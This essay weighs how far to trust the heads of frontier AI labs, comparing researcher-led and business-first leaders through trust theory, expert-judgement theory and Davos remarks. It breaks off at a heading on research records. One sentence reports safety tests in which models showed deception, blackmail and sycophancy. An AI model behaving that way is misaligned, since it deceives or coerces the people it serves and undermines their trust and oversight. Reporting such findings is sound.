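# Judging the Heads of Frontier AI Labs: Research Record, Conduct and Trust

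## Who runs the frontier labs, and what trusting them involves

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. Its lab head is the person with the most executive authority over it, whatever their title. There are few lab heads, and they have a lot of discretion. In April 2025, Pillay wrote in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that private-sector leaders' decisions mattered more than ever, because new models were arriving monthly and the US administration seemed uninterested in regulating them. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the people leading the technology carried a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much".

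Observers disagree about which lab heads deserve trust, and much of the disagreement begins with their careers. A lab is researcher-led if its head previously worked mainly in scientific or technical research, and business-first if its head worked mainly in founding, funding or managing companies. Lab heads draw this distinction too. In a World Economic Forum transcript from January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes Google's research arm and Anthropic as "led by researchers" and predicts that such companies will succeed. Amodei is a former researcher, so the remark flatters him, and it makes sense to check how well the labels fit before relying on them.

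### The people in charge

Ten labs and their heads come up most often in this argument. The table's last column gives the date of the latest evidence that each person held the job.

| Lab head | Lab | Training | Earlier career | Route to the post | In post as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Left Stanford without a degree | Founded Loopt, a location-sharing start-up; ran the start-up investor Y Combinator | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015; became chief executive in 2019 | October 2026 |
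| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Doctorate at Princeton on the physics of neural circuits | Research at Baidu, Google and OpenAI | Left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | October 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Computer science at Cambridge; doctorate in neuroscience at University College London | Designed video games and ran a games studio, then did brain research | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010; sold it to Google in 2014 | October 2026 |
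| Elon Musk | xAI | Bachelor's degrees in physics and economics | Founded internet companies and SpaceX; runs Tesla | Co-founded OpenAI, left it, and founded xAI in 2023 | April 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, with Alexandr Wang | Meta | Zuckerberg left Harvard and Wang left MIT, both before graduating | Zuckerberg built Facebook; Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data | Zuckerberg hired Wang in 2025 to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs | November 2026 |
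| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | Left Oxford without a degree | Charity and policy work; co-founded DeepMind; ran the start-up Inflection | Microsoft hired Suleyman from Inflection in March 2024 | December 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Doctorate in computer science at Toronto | Research at Google; co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | Co-founded SSI in 2024; became chief executive in 2025 | July 2026 |
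| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | Two engineering degrees at Zhejiang University | Co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm | Founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money | 2025 |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot AI | Doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon | Language-model research; co-founded the start-up Recurrent AI | Co-founded Moonshot in 2023 | 2025 |
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral AI | Doctorate in machine learning at Inria, the French computing institute | Researcher at DeepMind in Paris | Co-founded Mistral in 2023 | 2025 |

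The evidence for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis is a set of profiles in *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026). *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) identifies Suleyman as chief executive of Microsoft AI, and *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives Wang's title as chief AI officer. The rows for Musk, Liang, Yang and Mensch describe 2025, so they would not show any later change in who leads those four labs.

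Amodei, Sutskever and Mensch are clearly researchers. Yang mostly is too, though he also had a start-up on the side. Altman and Zuckerberg are clearly business-first. Musk has a physics degree but no research career, so xAI also belongs on the business side. The other heads are harder to classify.

Hassabis has the strongest scientific reputation of anyone in the table, with a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. "Researcher-led" is right if his time at DeepMind counts, and it seems more sensible to count it, since DeepMind worked as a research lab for years before it had much to sell. Judged only on the years before 2010, he is a games entrepreneur with a doctorate, having spent about seven years running a games studio and about five in neuroscience.

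Suleyman co-founded the same lab without any scientific training, after working for a telephone helpline and in London's city government. Neither "researcher-led" nor "business-first" describes that start, though running Inflection puts Suleyman closer to business-first. Liang is also hard to classify. Liang's hedge fund is a business, but it made its money from machine learning, and Liang trained as an engineer. People could probably use DeepSeek as evidence for either kind of lab, which is a reason to give it little weight.

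At some companies it is also unclear who the lab head is. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang got the job at Meta after a phone call in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed, and a long memo two days later on what Wang would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and considered Wang "the sharpest entrepreneur" of a generation. Wang runs the lab, but Zuckerberg approves the spending, so Zuckerberg has the better claim to be called its head.

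Microsoft splits the work further. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) identifies Ali Farhadi, a computer scientist who previously ran the Allen Institute for AI, as leader of the Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own frontier models. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, runs Copilot, the assistant that most Microsoft customers encounter. *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he oversees 11,000 people. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, is senior to all of them. We therefore learn less about Microsoft by judging Suleyman than we learn about Anthropic by judging Amodei.

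It is unclear whether SSI counts as a frontier lab. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) noted that it had no product in July 2026. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that it had raised $7 billion and suggested that a first release might be close. The table includes SSI because of Sutskever's record and the company's funding, but outsiders have nothing of its own to test until it releases a model.

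### What a lab head decides

The largest decision is usually how much to spend. Zuckerberg recalled discussing a cheque of "like $100 billion or $200 billion" in late 2025 and asking Wang whether the plan would work. The figure was off the cuff, but Witman puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion the year before. Wang also said that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, repeatedly warned that a bad model would be very bad financially. Spending on this scale gives a lab head a strong reason to release whatever model results.

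That pressure affects release dates. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, told Pillay of several cases in which AI teams had to cut corners and skip steps to launch before a competitor. She named no lab in that remark, but her account shows that whoever has authority over the release date can decide whether testers get more time.

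Computing power works similarly. A lab has a limited number of chips, and while it uses some to study whether a model is safe, it can't use them to train the next one or serve customers. The lab head decides how to divide them, or appoints whoever does, and outsiders seldom see the figures.

The chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026 after a close look at SSI's highly confidential research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). An investor was thus able to inspect work that the public cannot, at a lab whose stated single goal is a safe superintelligence. The two companies did not publish the financial details, though several newspapers put the sum at $5 billion. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months.

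Finally, a lab's board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the chief executive largely controls what the board hears. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour. He was back within days, and OpenAI later said that a law firm's review had found no conduct that required removal.

### Three grounds for trust

Outsiders learn of most of these decisions afterwards, if at all. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) includes a similar situation in its definition of trust. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

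The definition excludes some things that people often call trust, such as predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. You can also cooperate with someone you distrust if a third party will punish any cheating. Someone who would let Altman or Amodei build powerful AI only under an inspector's supervision is therefore relying on the inspector, and could hold the same view whatever the character of either man.

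Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes a person trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three.

- **Ability** is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain. It does not carry over automatically: an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the person wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it. The authors' model case is a mentor with a personal attachment to a protégé.
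- **Integrity** means that the person keeps to a set of principles, and that you find those principles acceptable. Someone devoted to profit at all costs may be entirely consistent and still fail, unless you share the devotion.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can each be high while the others are low. Benevolence is difficult to apply to lab heads because they have no personal attachment to the billions of people their products may affect. The nearest substitute is a general concern for humanity, which any of them can easily claim. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to count most early in a relationship, before the truster has direct evidence of benevolence. They had colleagues at work in mind, but members of the public never really get past that early stage with a lab head. The public can rely on the kind of evidence that Mayer and colleagues list under integrity: whether past actions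 are consistent, whether deeds match words, and what credible third parties report.

Ability without integrity deserves separate treatment, because ability is the quality a research career most directly demonstrates. Mayer and colleagues describe a highly able manager who treats other people badly but is generous to one employee. The employee may trust the manager, or may wonder how long it will be until the same treatment arrives. The authors leave the case open. With a lab head the stakes push toward an answer, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a lab head's ability multiplies good and bad results alike by a factor $a$. The person acts in your interest with probability $p$, which is worth $G$ to you, and against it otherwise, which costs you $L$. The expected result is

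$$a\,[\,pG - (1-p)L\,]$$

If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the bracket is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. Ability multiplies the bracket from outside, so doubling it doubles the expected gain or loss but can't turn a loss into a gain. An incompetent schemer at the head of a lab would train a mediocre model and lose the best staff, while a brilliant one would end up with a strong model, the best staff and the money.

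This is too simple, because some harm comes from error. A more able person makes fewer errors, so ability should raise $p$ somewhat. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that a well-meaning mentor who lacks ability can seriously damage a career. How much ability helps therefore depends on whether one mainly fears accidents or bad faith, and people who rank the lab heads differently often seem to disagree about which to fear more.

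The three grounds have some support from fieldwork. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) describes a company that introduced an appraisal system its employees found more acceptable. Over nine months, their trust in top management rose, and perceptions of ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link between the new system and the rise in trust. The employees were judging their own bosses, so the result applies only loosely to a public judging strangers, but it is notable that a change of procedure raised trust in the managers.

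### How an outsider can judge

Most people cannot assess the technical claims that lab heads make. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably believe one expert over another while remaining a novice. He lists five sources of evidence, some of which are more usable than others for judging lab heads.

**Arguments.** A novice can listen to both sides, but many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other never manages a reply, that is some indirect evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, since skilled debaters can give them without the knowledge. Lab heads get a lot of practice at giving such answers in interviews. Where a lab keeps its research secret, as SSI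 does, outsiders cannot hear the premises at all.

**Agreement among experts.** Numbers seem as if they should help, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when they do not. Let $H$ be the claim in dispute, $X$ the fact that a first expert believes it, and $Y$ the fact that a second does. The two beliefs together support $H$ to the degree

$$\frac{P(X \,\&\, Y \mid H)}{P(X \,\&\, Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \,\&\, H)}{P(Y \mid X \,\&\, \text{not-}H)}$$

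Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe $H$ when it is true as when it is false. If a second, equally reliable expert reasons independently and also believes $H$, the ratio rises to sixteen. If the second expert instead follows the first 80 per cent of the time, whether $H$ is true or false, the ratio stays at four. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general, but he grants that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

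Seven of the ten lab heads came from two organisations, so their opinions are not fully independent. Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Amodei all worked at or helped to found OpenAI, while Hassabis, Suleyman and Mensch all worked at DeepMind. When Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the same statement on extinction risk in May 2023, their agreement carried some weight, but less than if each had reached that view separately. Press portraits can overlap in the same way. VandeHei's sketches of Amodei as survivalist, Altman as seller and Hassabis as scientist condense a book and interviews by the journalist Kevin Roose, so the two writers' accounts count as one source.

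**Credentials.** Goldman's third source is the appraisal of an expert by other experts, including degrees and professional standing. Outsiders can check these credentials easily, and they make up most of the table above. They show ability in research, but give no information about integrity and little about whether someone can run a company of several thousand people.

Goldman counts an expert's interests and biases among the more accessible facts about them. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. But interests help distinguish two experts only when one has them and the other does not, and every lab head has money and standing at stake in AI. The Parliament of Australia's *When experts conflict* advises treating a conflict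 of interest as a reason to look more closely at a claim, not as proof that the claim is false, which seems right for this case. Amodei's prediction that researcher-led companies would win, for example, was self-serving but may be correct.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence about whom to trust. Novices can use it because a statement that only specialists can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. Only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone whose predictions are repeatedly right must know something, even if the novice never learns how they make them. The same method tests integrity when applied to promises. If a lab head says publicly what the lab will do by some date, the novice can check on that date whether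 the lab did it.

Lab heads make many forecasts, some easier to score than others. At Davos, Amodei guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most, perhaps all, of a software engineer's job, which sets January 2027 as the latest date. Hassabis stood by his estimate of a 50 per cent chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. No single outcome can prove a 50 per cent forecast wrong, so judging a forecaster who gives such probabilities requires many forecasts, all recorded in advance.

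## Researcher or business executive: the two cases

Amodei made the case for researcher-led labs in two appearances at Davos in January 2026. On a panel he said that such labs will succeed, and in an interview he said that scientists take more responsibility for what they build. The first claim is mainly about ability, while the second is about benevolence and integrity.

### What Amodei said at Davos

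On the panel with Hassabis, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked Amodei whether labs without a giant parent company could last until they had enough revenue. Amodei described Anthropic's growth and then, unprompted, compared the company with Google. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that both had had a good year and that both treat hard scientific problems as a "North Star". Minton Beddoes replied that she would resist asking what would happen to companies not led by researchers (OpenAI was the obvious example), because she knew he wouldn't answer.

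Amodei also added a qualifier, "or the research part of the company". The newsletter Sources, in *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, quotes the remark without it, which makes the claim look simpler than it was. Amodei needed the qualifier because Hassabis runs Google's AI research but not Google itself. But it weakens the argument a lot, because researchers run the research part of nearly every frontier lab, including OpenAI, which leaves hardly any companies to compare with the researcher-led ones. The claim is more interesting if it concerns the person who also controls the money and the release dates. By that standard, Anthropic is a clear example of a researcher-led company and Google is a doubtful one.

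Amodei made the claim about ethics in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* the same week. Chiang provides a transcript in *Read With Me*. Amodei describes AI as combining decades of mostly academic research with the infrastructure and cash of the internet companies. As a result, he says, some labs are headed by people with a scientific background and others by people from the generation of social media entrepreneurs. He says scientists have a long tradition of thinking about the effects of their technology and "not ducking responsibility". They set out to create something for the world, so they worry when it could go wrong. He says social media entrepreneurs had a very different motivation, were subject to different "selection effects", and interacted with consumers differently, or "you might say manipulated" them.

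A selection effect here means an industry's tendency to promote people with certain traits. If social media companies grew by holding people's attention, the founders who rose to the top were disproportionately those who were good at that and did not mind doing it. This argument is reasonable for Zuckerberg but fits the other business-first heads less well. Altman's start-up Loopt was a kind of social app, but it stayed small, and he made his name by investing in other people's companies. Musk entered social media only in 2022, when he bought Twitter.

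Scientists go through selection too. Universities reward whoever publishes a result first, and running a frontier lab requires deciding to build the technology and persuading investors to fund it, which rules out researchers who thought it too dangerous to build. Amodei and Hassabis met those requirements just as Altman did, so a habit of responsibility that is common among scientists might be weaker or stronger among the few who become lab heads.

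When the interviewer asked Amodei whether competition had compromised Anthropic's safety principles, he answered that it is very hard to fight your own business incentives, and easier to choose a business model that requires less fighting. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it doesn't need to maximise the engagement of a billion free users. That seems right, but it explains Anthropic's behaviour by its business model rather than by Amodei's research background. An entrepreneur who sold AI to businesses would have the same freedom, while Hassabis, a scientist, works at an advertising company, where he would face the temptation to maximise engagement. On this account, a research background matters only if it made Amodei more likely to choose the better business model. It may have done, though selling to businesses has also brought in a great deal of money.

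Amodei benefits from both claims. Predicting that companies like Anthropic will win helps it raise money, which Minton Beddoes mentioned on stage it was doing at an extraordinary valuation. A reputation for responsibility helps with recruits, cautious corporate customers and regulators.

Some outside observers drew similar conclusions. Romero (2026), in *How the Businessmen Lost the AI Race*, saw a fundamental shift in the industry and found it telling that Hassabis and Amodei were at Davos and Altman was not. Altman's absence is weak evidence, since Sources noted that he was reportedly in the Middle East raising tens of billions of dollars, a task that a business-first head is supposed to be good at. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* asked which of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman to trust most with the planet's future, and gave Hassabis as a preliminary answer. Hassabis and Amodei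 both have research backgrounds, so something else must also have counted in choosing between them.

### How a research background could help

Amodei did not explain on the panel how having a researcher in charge leads to success. The most natural explanation is that a researcher can judge technical claims first-hand. Lab heads often have to accept or reject such claims, for example that a training method will still work at a larger scale or that an alarming test result is a fluke. A former researcher can ask for the raw results and notice what is missing. A head who came from business has to decide which adviser to believe, with billions of dollars at stake, and so faces Goldman's problem of the novice and the experts.

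A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lab faces four big technical choices, its advisers split evenly on each, and it must get all four right to stay at the frontier. A head who guesses has about a 6 per cent chance of getting them all right ($0.5^4$), while one who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance ($0.7^4$). A moderate advantage on each choice makes the lab almost four times as likely to stay at the frontier.

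But a business-first head could appoint a chief scientist who is right 70 per cent of the time, follow the advice every time, and get the same 24 per cent. This head needs to judge well only once, when making the appointment. Even a blind pick between that scientist and one who merely guesses would give about 15 per cent. So delegation can recover most of the advantage for someone who is good at judging people. It also leaves the lab exposed if the scientist leaves, as Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. (Real labs can recover from some mistakes, so the true differences are probably smaller.)

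First-hand judgement does not produce agreement, either. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, describes three eminent researchers who looked at the same technology and disagreed:

- Amodei expected models to reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years.
- Hassabis said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level intelligence and might need one or two more breakthroughs. Among the gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously and better long-term memory.
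- Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025, said that large language models would never get there. He argued that they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world, and he wants to train systems on video that can.

Altman had said that AI was already starting to pass human level, which puts him closer to Amodei than Hassabis or LeCun is. Knowing who had been a researcher would not have helped predict these positions. It would have helped more to know what they were building, at least for Amodei, who sells large language models, and LeCun, who has founded a company to develop the alternative. Research experience lets people form their own view of the technology, but it may also attach them to their own approach.

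Researchers may also prefer to work for someone who understands what they do. Hassabis told the panel that he was always confident of catching up because his organisation had the "deepest and broadest research bench". He added that the task had been to marshal it and bring back the focus of a start-up, which sounds like a management task. LeCun said that Meta's decision to focus exclusively on language models and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres contributed to his departure, and that his doubts had made him unpopular. His departure could mean that a business-first head drove away a great scientist, or that Zuckerberg backed the better approach and lost someone who disagreed with it.

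OpenAI's history is mixed in a similar way. Altman and Musk, neither of them a researcher, helped found a lab that attracted Sutskever and Amodei, who both later left to start their own labs. Entrepreneurs with money and an exciting aim can evidently hire excellent researchers, but they may find it harder to keep them.

A researcher should also be better at judging which experiments deserve a lab's limited computing power. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, but they can see what a lab chooses not to build. Amodei said that Anthropic does not generate photos or videos because business customers have little use for them, and that it could contract with another company for a model if it needed one. OpenAI, by contrast, launched Sora, which Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* describes as a viral video app. Video takes a lot of computing power, so Anthropic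 presumably had more left for its main models. However, an executive who knew the corporate software market could have made the same choice, because it was more a judgement about customers than about science.

Finally, people who have trained models may recognise danger earlier and know what to test for. Amodei pointed to tests in which models showed deception, blackmail and sycophancy, and to Anthropic's work on interpretability, which tries to understand a model by examining its internal workings. He conceded that some other labs run such tests and that Anthropic had not been perfect. Hassabis said DeepMind had thought since its start about bad actors repurposing AI for harm.

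On the panel, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. When Minton Beddoes suggested that Amodei could slow down, he said no, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

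This may well be a good reason to continue, but a lab head who cared only about winning would continue too. To tell the two motives apart, outsiders need cases where caution puts the lab at a disadvantage, such as when a safety promise has become inconvenient to keep.

### What a lab needs besides research

Amodei concedes much of the premise of the business-first case. He told the *Journal* that the scale AI needs has come only from large internet and social media companies, and that private markets can supply only so much capital. According to *Caps out, knives out* (2026), by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, were all expected to go public that year. A lab that can't afford chips can't test even a brilliant idea at the scale where it matters.

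Altman is the main example of what a business-first head can add. VandeHei, summarising Roose, credits him with an ability to sell anyone on anything and an "unshakable belief in limitless scaling". These strengths reinforce each other. If making models larger keeps improving them, the scarce skill is persuading people to pay for them, and a head who believes in scaling early will start raising money and reserving chips before others see the need. By October 2025, OpenAI had announced plans to build computing capacity with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle. Altman was already discussing the next shortage that month, arguing in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that energy is the limiting factor in building chips.

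Some of the best evidence that this works comes from OpenAI's competitors, who have no reason to flatter Altman. Some told Sources they were frustrated that OpenAI was shutting them out of deals, and complained that an unprofitable company had not shown it would have the revenue to pay for its commitments. Both complaints could be fair, because reserving capacity before the revenue exists gives OpenAI an advantage if demand arrives but leaves it with a very large bill if it doesn't.

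A lab also needs products. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* treats OpenAI as a consumer technology company. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by April 2026. No researcher-led lab is known to have built a chatbot that popular on its own. But researchers can have a sense for products. Amodei described noticing that people who could not program were struggling with a command line to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for planning projects and organising folders. He took this as unmet demand, and within about two weeks Anthropic had built an easier version called Cowork, using its own model to write almost all of the code.

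Distribution also matters, and Nadella is the best example. ETC Journal's *The Global AI Power-12* (2026) points out that Microsoft can put AI in front of employees who may never compare models or visit a specialist chatbot. It credits Nadella with keeping Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI while giving Microsoft room to train its own models and design its own chips. An agreement in February 2026 allowed for OpenAI's partnership with Amazon and preserved Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and a share of its revenue. Nadella obtained frontier models by leaving much of the science to another company, which is about as far as delegation can go. This also made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI, which is one reason for it to want its own models.

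Meta is the hardest case for the view that a business-first head can leave the science to a chief scientist. It had money, chips, billions of users and LeCun, but its Llama 4 models still disappointed. Zuckerberg pursued language models against LeCun's advice, so one could argue that he never really delegated. But following that advice would have turned Meta away from the method behind all of the leading models. When the chief scientist disagrees with most of the field, the lab head has to take a side on a scientific question, and being good at hiring doesn't help much with that.

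The Economist makes a historical argument for business-first leaders, saying that tycoons have repeatedly brought new technologies to the masses, often without having invented them. It cites a study by Shari Eli and colleagues, who found that Henry Ford's cheap Model T largely explains why Americans were the first to adopt cars widely. It also cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, who credit "transformative entrepreneurs" with turning inventions into long-run growth.

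The Economist concludes from this that tycoons are "a necessary condition of innovation", but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It picked the five leading figures in each of 11 waves of technology that had succeeded in America, so every wave was certain to have tycoons. Showing that they were necessary would require looking for technologies that spread without them. The narrower point about Ford is more convincing. The article also notes that earlier tycoons brought new dangers along with new products, so a talent for spreading technology is an advantage only if the technology is safe enough to spread.

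Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, made the moral argument for this side. After OpenAI decided to test advertisements in ChatGPT, Hassabis told Sources it was interesting that the company had done so this early, and that maybe it felt it needed more revenue. The next day Amodei made his comment about not needing to monetise a billion free users. Lehane replied that someone has to pay for the computing if the public is to have access, and that he would gladly discuss advertising with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world", meaning Google. He called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic", and said that critics who come from selling AI to businesses tend not to think about broad access.

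Lehane's reply bears on the claim that scientists are more responsible, though he was not answering it directly. A lab head who worries about AI's effects and sells mainly to companies is still deciding who gets to use it. Sources called the democratic framing "a nice bit of spin" and noted that OpenAI was aggressively pursuing Anthropic's business customers. Lehane has a job to do and Amodei has a company to promote, but each seems to be partly right. Advertising lets people who can't pay use a good model, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them on the app. The harm depends on how OpenAI designs the advertising, which it had only decided to test at the time of Davos.

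Lehane also argued that people who warn about job losses should say what they are doing about them. Amodei had given a partial answer the day before, when he mentioned an index that tracks which tasks people use Claude for, help for workers to adapt, and a role for government in distributing the gains. He described the index as a first step and not a solution, and much of the rest is up to governments, so Lehane's challenge is still partly unanswered.

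### What revenue shows

Revenue is the most obvious test of whether researcher-led companies succeed. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. He told the *Journal* that the figures were rounded, and Sources reported him saying that Anthropic had nearly reached a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $10 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's executives, meanwhile, were advertising a run rate of $4 billion for their API business, which sells developers access to OpenAI's models.

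These two run rates aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's covers the whole company, while OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. Anthropic seems to have been ahead in selling models to developers and companies, but we can't tell from these figures which company was bigger overall.

Any comparison of revenue also depends on how each lab counts sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. A lab that counts partner sales in full records $100 of revenue and a $30 cost. A lab that counts only its own share records $70 of revenue. Both labs keep $70, but the first reports about 1.4 times as much revenue.

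Anthropic's growth fits Amodei's claim about success, but he made the claim after that growth, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. He also told the panel that it would be "crazy" if the tenfold yearly growth literally continued.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in many ways besides their heads. The most important difference is probably their customers, since businesses pay for Claude while most people use ChatGPT for free. Choosing a profitable market is normally considered a business skill, so someone who favours business-first leaders could cite Anthropic's revenue as evidence for their side. The number of people who use the product is closer to what Lehane had in mind, and on that measure ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are strong evidence for OpenAI.

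The other labs add little evidence, because Google and Microsoft sell AI inside larger products, which makes it hard to isolate what their models earn. Revenue also doesn't test the claim about ethics, since responsible and reckless labs can both sell a lot of software. Faster sales growth also makes it more expensive to delay a release.

### The portraits by Roose and The Economist

Two widely read accounts from 2026 compare the lab heads as people, and neither divides them neatly into researchers and executives. *The AGI Chronicles* (Roose, 2026) draws on unpublished company documents and more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. VandeHei's sketches of survivalist, seller and scientist draw on Roose's account.

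The sketch of Amodei relies heavily on the atomic bomb to explain him. He used to give every new Anthropic employee a history of its making, and he has likened himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, urged other physicists to keep it secret, drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that launched the Manhattan Project, and then fought to restrain the use of the bomb. He belongs to the scientific tradition of responsibility that Amodei praised at Davos, but his example is not entirely reassuring, because he took his responsibility very seriously and still helped create a bomb whose use he could not stop. VandeHei reads Amodei as someone who thinks he must get there before the reckless do, though VandeHei finds it unclear whether the reckless are China or Altman. That belief would give Amodei good reason both to warn people and to hurry.

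In the same account, Altman's salesmanship raised enormous sums and turned a non-profit into a company on its way to the stock market, but VandeHei finds the purpose behind it a "mystery". In effect, he rates Altman highly on one kind of ability and leaves open whether he is benevolent.

Of the three heads, Hassabis fits a simple version of the researcher case least well. He had expected a lab governed by scientists and global leaders to develop AI and show it to the public only after solving the big problems, which is close to what Amodei's claim about scientists would predict. But by VandeHei's account, Hassabis, the most celebrated scientist of the three, was also deeply sceptical of the scaling laws that Amodei and the business-first Altman relied on. He sold DeepMind to Google and ended up in a commercial race rather than the kind of lab he wanted.

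In a podcast interview about *The Infinity Machine*, a book with Hassabis as its protagonist, Sebastian Mallaby drew a more concrete contrast between Hassabis's papers in *Nature* and the white papers that Altman's company posts on its website. A journal's referees can demand changes, while a company decides for itself what goes into a white paper. This is a real difference in scientific habits, though Google also publishes its own reports on its Gemini language models.

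In April 2026, The Economist compared Amodei, Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman with the tycoons of earlier technologies. It ranked them by power and did not judge who deserved it. The ranking used the peak revenue, employment and market value of each person's companies, their personal wealth, and a subjective score for their control of the business. Henry Ford came first, partly because his family owned the whole firm after 1919. Musk came eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of businesses other than AI, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were all in the bottom half. OpenAI's board can dismiss Altman, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis reports to a boss.

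The ranking matters because a head whom nobody can dismiss requires more trust than one who answers to somebody. By that measure, Altman belongs with the two researchers rather than with Musk and Zuckerberg. A companion editorial, The Economist's *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), asked whether a handful of men should be entrusted with the technology at all and argued that a laissez-faire approach was no longer tenable.

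### Where the two cases part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is acceptable in exchange for wider access. Much of it turns on questions of fact:

- **Do lab heads with research records make better technical bets than business-first heads with good advisers?** Credentials can't answer this, given how far apart Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun are. It takes a comparison of what each person predicted or funded with what happened.
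- **Do organisations do better under experts in their core work?** Ten lab heads are too few for statistics, but there are studies of expert leaders in other fields, where researchers can compare many more organisations.
- **Do scientists behave more responsibly when it is expensive?** The relevant evidence is whether they kept safety promises after these became inconvenient, whether their warnings went against their interests, and whether colleagues found them honest. If Amodei is right about scientists, the researcher-led labs should do noticeably better on these points.
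- **How much does the person matter, compared with the business model and whoever can overrule them?** If a scientist at an advertising company and an entrepreneur at the same company would make much the same decisions, both cases are arguing about the wrong thing.

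## How to read a lab head's research record

Anyone comparing researchers with business-first heads needs to know what research each lab head has done. The papers are easy to find, but it is hard to tell from them who did what. Papers on frontier AI models often have dozens of authors, sometimes hundreds, and the list may include both someone who spent a year writing the code and someone who came to a few meetings.

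### Author order and contribution statements

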